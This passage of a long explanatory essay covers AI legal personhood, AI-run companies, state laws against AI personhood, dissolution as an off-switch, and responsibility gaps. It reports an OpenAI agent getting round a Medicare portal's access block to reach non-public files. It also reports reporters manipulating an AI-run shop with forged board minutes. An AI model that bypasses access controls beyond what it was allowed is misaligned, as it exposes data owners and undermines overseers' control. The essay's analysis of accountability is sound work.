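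He expects such companies to do best in crime. Software can't go to prison, doesn't fear death and can copy itself, and a company would let it trade under a name without revealing that it was software. He argues that governments would struggle to respond because they compete to sell company charters. A company can do business almost anywhere while remaining subject to the company law of the place where it registered. If that law becomes stricter, it can register elsewhere. In 2005 more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from registering companies, so states like Delaware have little reason to drive them away with stricter laws.

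LoPucki also complained that most American states didn't ask who owned a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

How worrying this is depends on what a company would let an AI system do that it couldn't do otherwise. An AI system that could run a criminal business could presumably also pay a person to act as its front, and Bayern notes that someone could register a company under a false member's name. The police can also search for a company and freeze its accounts. LoPucki's point about charters is more persuasive, because it applies to lawful businesses too. A state that wanted a human in charge of every company would have to worry about companies from states that didn't require one.

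### From theory to practice

A registrar would rarely have to decide whether to accept Bayern's scheme. The registrar receives Anna's form while she is still a member, the operating agreement is private, and the registrar may never learn that she has left. A company of this kind could therefore already be on a register.

A court would have to rule on a company run by AI only if somebody challenged it. In 2019 Bayern was still predicting how judges would read the statutes, though he thought a favourable ruling in one state would be enough. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) still discusses such companies as something the law might come to accommodate.

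Some laws come fairly close to giving AI systems legal powers the way corporations gained them. Wyoming in 2021 and the Marshall Islands in 2022 recognized decentralized autonomous organizations, which make decisions partly through programs on a shared digital ledger. But the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* explains that laws like these assume human members who vote on proposals.

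People have also put software in charge of businesses without changing its legal status. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL wasn't legally a director, but the human directors agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL approved. This gave VITAL something like a veto, which the directors could have revoked at their next meeting.

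In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, while a company called Andon Labs did the physical work. Claude found suppliers and set prices, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and lost money. A later version with newer models did better. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar AI-run machine in its newsroom that winter, reporters gave the software forged minutes of a board meeting that had suspended the AI "chief executive". The software accepted the minutes and made everything free.

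The forgery suggests why legal powers would be of little use to some present systems. A company that gives its stock to anyone with a convincing document will soon lose its $80,000. More careful systems may avoid that mistake, and in both shops people still owned the money and had the final say.

### Laws against AI personhood

American legislators have mostly moved to rule out legal personhood for AI systems. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Idaho and Utah laws bar any government body from recognizing an AI system as a legal person.

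Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill by large majorities in April 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills the governor signed, but The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states with such laws by November, which is consistent with the governor having signed it. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and other states have considered their own.

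The sponsors' reasons vary. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies shouldn't be able to blame their software for accidents (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A Washington State legislator proposed a ban on legal personhood after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. His bill covers AI along with the weather and astronomical objects.

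In the Regulatory Review essay, Tony Rost objects that none of these laws has an expiry date, although scientists disagree about whether future AI systems could be conscious. Rost suggests that legislators should have to renew the laws after ten years or so. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animal rights, has challenged Utah's law in court.

None of this necessarily stops Anna. A law denying personhood to software doesn't prevent a company from being a legal person, and in Bayern's scheme the company owns the machines. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports on a bill that goes further and would bar an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director. Even that might not stop Anna, because Anna's LLC has no manager or director, only an operating agreement that requires it to do what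 the software decides.

At the hearing on Missouri's bill, a representative of the state's Chamber of Commerce said the bill's unclear definitions would deter companies from investing in the state. Officials who take such warnings seriously may leave the definitions loose or drop the bill.

Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a kind of company, similar to a single-member LLC, that an AI agent would run entirely. The proposal may never become law. If it does, it will probably affect other states too, because they generally leave a company's internal management to the state that chartered it. Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require that a human control every AI system and that courts be able to read the reasons for its decisions.

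### Is dissolution an off-switch?

Alexander and Simon are less worried about companies run by AI, because states create corporations and can dissolve them at their discretion. They conclude that states already have an off-switch for corporations. Their paper is mainly about future AI systems that the law might treat as natural persons, like human beings, with a right to go on existing. They argue that a state could still require an off-switch that pauses such a system and saves its computational state, much as it can quarantine people who are dangerous to others.

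This is plausible as a claim about rights, since few people think a state would violate a fundamental right of U.S. Steel by ending its legal existence. But dissolving Anna's company wouldn't turn off its software. The company would lose its power to own machines and sue contractors, and a court could appoint someone to take over its property, including its computers. If the software also ran on rented computers abroad, it might keep paying people in cryptocurrency to work for it.

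The word "discretion" also makes dissolving a company sound easier than it is. American states usually need a reason, such as fraud or failure to file reports, and judges can refuse. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, which the state had chartered in 1871, because its leaders had allegedly misused millions of dollars. In 2022 the judge rejected the request for dissolution but let the claims about the money continue. Courts are reluctant to dissolve a company even when its own members ask. Bayern quotes a Delaware judge who called dissolution a remedy that his court "grants sparingly".

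A company may also survive by changing form. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Standard Oil Company of Ohio to leave the trust through which John D. Rockefeller and his partners controlled most American oil refining. The partners ended the trust but kept control of its companies, and by 1899 they had reunited them under a company in New Jersey, where the law was more favorable. Software could change form faster. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarizes an argument that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread one business across many of them. A state that dissolved one would still have to find the rest.

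A state's power to shut down a company is least useful when people can't do without the company. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. If convicted, the bank could have lost its licence to operate in the United States. According to a later congressional report, British officials warned American officials that a prosecution might cause a financial disaster. The Justice Department still had the legal power to prosecute, but the potential damage was too great, and it settled for $1.9 billion instead.

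The public agency with 200,000 benefit claims a year would face the same difficulty. If the state dissolved the company that supplied the agency's model, and nobody took over the service, about 15,000 claims a month would go undecided. Suspending the model for a safety review would also leave claims undecided, even though a suspension can be reversed.

Governments have partly solved this problem for banks. Regulators can take over a failing bank on a Friday, remove its managers, and reopen it on Monday with the same tellers and accounts. This works because the managers are separate from the service. If one AI system both ran the supplier and decided the claims, the state might not be able to remove the management and keep the service. It would then need a replacement ready before it could safely dissolve the company.

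## Does calling AI a holder of power let people escape blame?

When HSBC settled its money-laundering case in 2012, American prosecutors charged none of its executives. The bank took the blame for what its people had done. Some critics of the idea that AI systems hold power fear a similar but worse result, in which the people who built, sold or failed to monitor a system blame it for the harm, and the system, unlike the bank, has no money to pay.

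### A ferry that sailed with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ferry capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The man whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked on him had gone to the bridge, and the captain assumed that the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had earlier asked the company for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers treated the request as a joke. The official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

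Prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter. At the time, English law held a company guilty only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty too, and courts wouldn't add several people's smaller failings together. In 1990 the judge told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two. The captain lost his licence for a year and the chief officer lost his for two.

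List uses the ferry to explain responsibility gaps, adapting a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when something that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, causes a harm, nobody else is fully responsible for that harm, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been. A man who owned and ran the ferry alone and had laughed off repeated requests for a warning light might well have gone to prison.

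List would hold a ferry company itself responsible, as well as anyone in it who was at fault, and punish it through its assets or its operating licence. He wouldn't accept the gap in responsibility, as we accept that nobody is to blame for a storm, because a company, unlike a storm, is an agent.

But wanting someone to blame doesn't make an entity responsible. List notes that a hurricane can do huge damage for which people bear little responsibility, and the hurricane isn't responsible either. An entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information it needs to do so, and controls which option it takes. The ferry company met the last two conditions fairly clearly, since its captains had reported the problem and it fitted lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

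The condition about moral judgment is harder to apply to managers who joked about safety. List looks for procedures, such as ethics committees, through which outsiders can challenge a company's actions and get reasons in reply. He and Pettit also argue that holding a group responsible can lead it to develop such procedures, much as a teenager may become responsible partly because her parents treat her as if she already is.

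Parliament eventually changed the law. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict an organization over a death if the way its senior managers ran it was a substantial part of a gross failure of care. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any one director was guilty. In 2011, a jury convicted the first company under this law, Cotswold Geotechnical, after a pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. The company had one director and a handful of staff. Assigning blame in such a small firm hardly requires a theory of group agency, because the director makes the decisions, but this director was too ill to stand trial.

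### Who shares the blame?

Holding the company responsible doesn't excuse the people in it. They can still share responsibility through List's three roles, as people can with an AI system.

| Role | At the ferry company | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | The officers who sailed without checking the doors | An operator who knowingly sets the agent to a harmful task |
| Authorizing | The directors who let the ships run this way | The owner who deploys it, or the regulator who permits it |
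| Designing | The managers who drew up the crew's duties | The engineers who trained it and set its limits |

Causing part of a harm isn't enough by itself to make someone answerable for it. A clerk who printed the ferry's timetable contributed to the voyage, but he didn't play any of these roles in a way that would make him answerable for the deaths. List also expects that everyone's shares of the blame will sometimes add up to less than we would have assigned to one person who did the whole thing.

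The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines can't be responsible for behaviour that they can't in principle predict. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, since somebody who drops bricks from a roof can't predict whom they will hit either. But List thinks there could still be a gap in responsibility if everyone involved with an AI system was careful and it caused harm anyway.

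### Moral machines, or somebody to pay

List doesn't want companies to escape punishment by blaming an algorithm. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine or war, only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. In either case, assets or insurance may be needed so that victims can be compensated.

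Engineers might try to build a moral agent by programming moral rules into it. This would make the agent easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all the rules. Engineers could instead train it on many examples of good decisions, which might capture human judgment better but would make the agent harder to check. List also favours an "ethical black box", an idea from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would let investigators reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

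*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, rejects both of his conditions. It argues that requiring moral agency would mean giving up too much. A medical system might misdiagnose fewer patients than doctors do without being able to reason about morality, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. That seems right about diagnostic tools. List could answer that he would allow such a tool as long as somebody took responsibility for it, so the dispute is mainly about his second condition.

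The reply objects that this condition creates too much responsibility. There was a gap because nobody was fully responsible for the harm, but the law would now make somebody fully liable just to fill it. Some company members have agreed to answer for their company, but nobody has that relation to an AI system. The reply suggests no-fault insurance instead, which would compensate patients without holding anyone liable.

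Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic system on 100,000 patients a year. It harms 200 of them, where doctors would have harmed 300. Compensation costs £50,000 per harmed patient, or £10 million in all. If the developer has to pay whether or not it was at fault, it will probably add about £100 to the price of each diagnosis. An insurance fund could raise the same sum through a levy of £100 per diagnosis. Either way, the patients receive the same compensation and the hospitals pay the same amount.

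Suppose the developer could halve the injuries by spending £3 million a year. If it is liable, it saves £5 million in compensation, so it has a good reason to spend the money. Under a levy, it saves nothing unless the fund charges less for safer systems.

The developer needn't bear the whole cost of being held liable, and liability of this kind doesn't imply that it did anything wrong. The reply is more persuasive about very large harms. According to the reply, the law probably doesn't already hold anyone liable without fault for harm on the scale of a mistaken military strike. A developer might also go bankrupt long before it had paid for such harm.

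### Can a machine be to blame at all?

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that robots or groups can be morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue that even if a robot had every capacity a moral agent needs, its history would excuse it, because engineers would have given it its values in a way that bypassed its own judgment. The robot would be like a person whose values somebody had implanted overnight.

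Children don't choose their first values either, but they usually have years to question them. A system that had spent a long time examining and revising its values might be harder to excuse on these grounds. In any case, the argument is about blame, not power. If kidnappers brainwashed a man into taking hostages, we might not blame him, but he would still have power over the hostages.

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, has long argued that states and other formal organizations can be moral agents because they can deliberate about what they ought to do and act on the result. In *AI and the Future of IR* (2024), she distinguishes this institutional moral agency from the synthetic moral agency that a machine might have, and she doesn't think existing AI systems qualify as moral agents. On her view, we could blame the ferry company but not a present-day AI system. She also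 worries that a leader who treats a machine's advice to attack as the machine's decision may feel less responsible for the war.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) tests AI systems against List and Pettit's conditions and thinks they fail, mainly on control. A language model might represent complex moral judgments without being able to act on them. For example, a model that scores benefit claims might call a rule cruel if asked, but be able only to apply it. Dai would rather treat AI as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decide what it does. The objection about control counts against AI power as well as AI responsibility, because a system that can't choose between options also fails Lazar's test for power.

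### An airline and its chatbot

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warn in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that legal personhood for AI systems could shield the people who make and use them from liability. Suppose a delivery company could make each of its robots a legal person with £1,000 in the bank. If a robot injured a cyclist who needed £500,000 in compensation, she could sue the robot but collect only £1,000.

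Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organization of more than twenty governments that bought and sold tin to keep the price stable. The council was a legal person. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing about £900 million. Its creditors sued the governments, but the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the debts belonged to the council alone. The governments later paid £182.5 million to settle, about a fifth of what the council owed.

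However, Bryson and her co-authors object to a legal status, and a system could hold power without it. A company that wanted to blame software lacking that status would have to persuade a court to treat the software as separate from the company anyway.

Air Canada seems to have tried to escape blame for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information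 on its website, whether a page or a chatbot provides it, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

Moffatt only had to show that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so nobody had to decide whether the chatbot had goals or meant to mislead him. One of List's referees suggested that the law could deal with many AI harms in much the same way. An employer often has to pay when an employee behaves unreasonably at work, and a company could likewise be liable for a system that behaves unreasonably while serving the company's purposes.

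### Who answered for the Medicare breach?

Intent matters more in criminal law. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information, the agent got round the block and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address.

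The police would probably have questioned a person who carried out the Medicare attack. But an AI agent can't hold intent, according to a lawyer in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), so prosecutors would have to prove fault in a person or a company. An OpenAI spokesperson said in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* that the company's models "took actions we did not intend". The Australian Federal Police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* suggests that OpenAI will face no consequences.

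That looks very much like a responsibility gap, though the harm was small. But the gap concerns criminal guilt for the break-in itself, and people could still be blamed for other decisions. OpenAI had built the agent, released it onto the internet, failed to notice the breach for weeks, and then delayed telling the government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better.

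The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which makes it sound like an actor in its own right, but he still took his complaint to Sam Altman. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task or a password. One can accept that and still think the agent chose how to get past the block.

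The case also shows that people can escape blame without claiming anything about AI agency, because nobody finds out what happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the law left such disclosures to their discretion, and said they would welcome a duty to report.

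In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is mandatory reporting. Another, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is that agencies consider a new offence of failure to prevent harm. A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Like the British reform that followed the ferry disaster, the offence would let courts convict a company for how it was run, without proof that the model or anyone at the company had intended the harm.

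The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". A developer may fairly say that the first break-in by one of its agents surprised it, but that argument gets weaker with every incident. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about misbehaviour by its agents.

### Can power and blame come apart?

Responsibility requires moral judgment but power doesn't, so something could hold power without being to blame for how it uses that power. It is less obvious that people could then bear all the blame.

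English politics once deliberately separated power from blame. Under the maxim that the king can do no wrong, Parliament blamed ministers for royal policy. In 1678 the House of Commons impeached the Earl of Danby over letters that offered Louis XIV English neutrality in return for money, although Charles II had written his approval on them. Danby spent nearly five years in the Tower of London, while Charles kept his throne. People still recognized that Charles held power. The arrangement also gave ministers a reason to refuse bad orders, because they expected to take the blame.

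An AI system could be in the king's position and its developer in Danby's, but Danby could have refused to write the letters. On Lazar's test, an AI system very likely has power only if no other agent effectively controls it, so the stronger the case that the system has power, the less its developer could usually do to stop it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly thinks it would be unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for what an autonomous weapon does if the officer had no control over it.

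Calling an AI system powerful can sound like an excuse for its developer, but the excuse covers only the time when the developer had no control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we still blame him for getting into the car. Likewise, a developer that releases a system nobody can stop is to blame for releasing it, and its claim to have lost control is closer to admitting fault than to excusing it. If courts accepted loss of control as a defence, developers could save money by monitoring their systems less closely.

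People can't always bear all the blame, though. The developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, or everyone who chose to release the system may be dead. Anna's vending machine company might still be running fifty years after she left it, and its software might begin to cheat customers in a way she couldn't have foreseen. Insurance might repay the customers, but it would be hard to blame Anna, and that wouldn't make the software blameworthy. Some of the blame might belong to nobody, even if the software clearly held the power.
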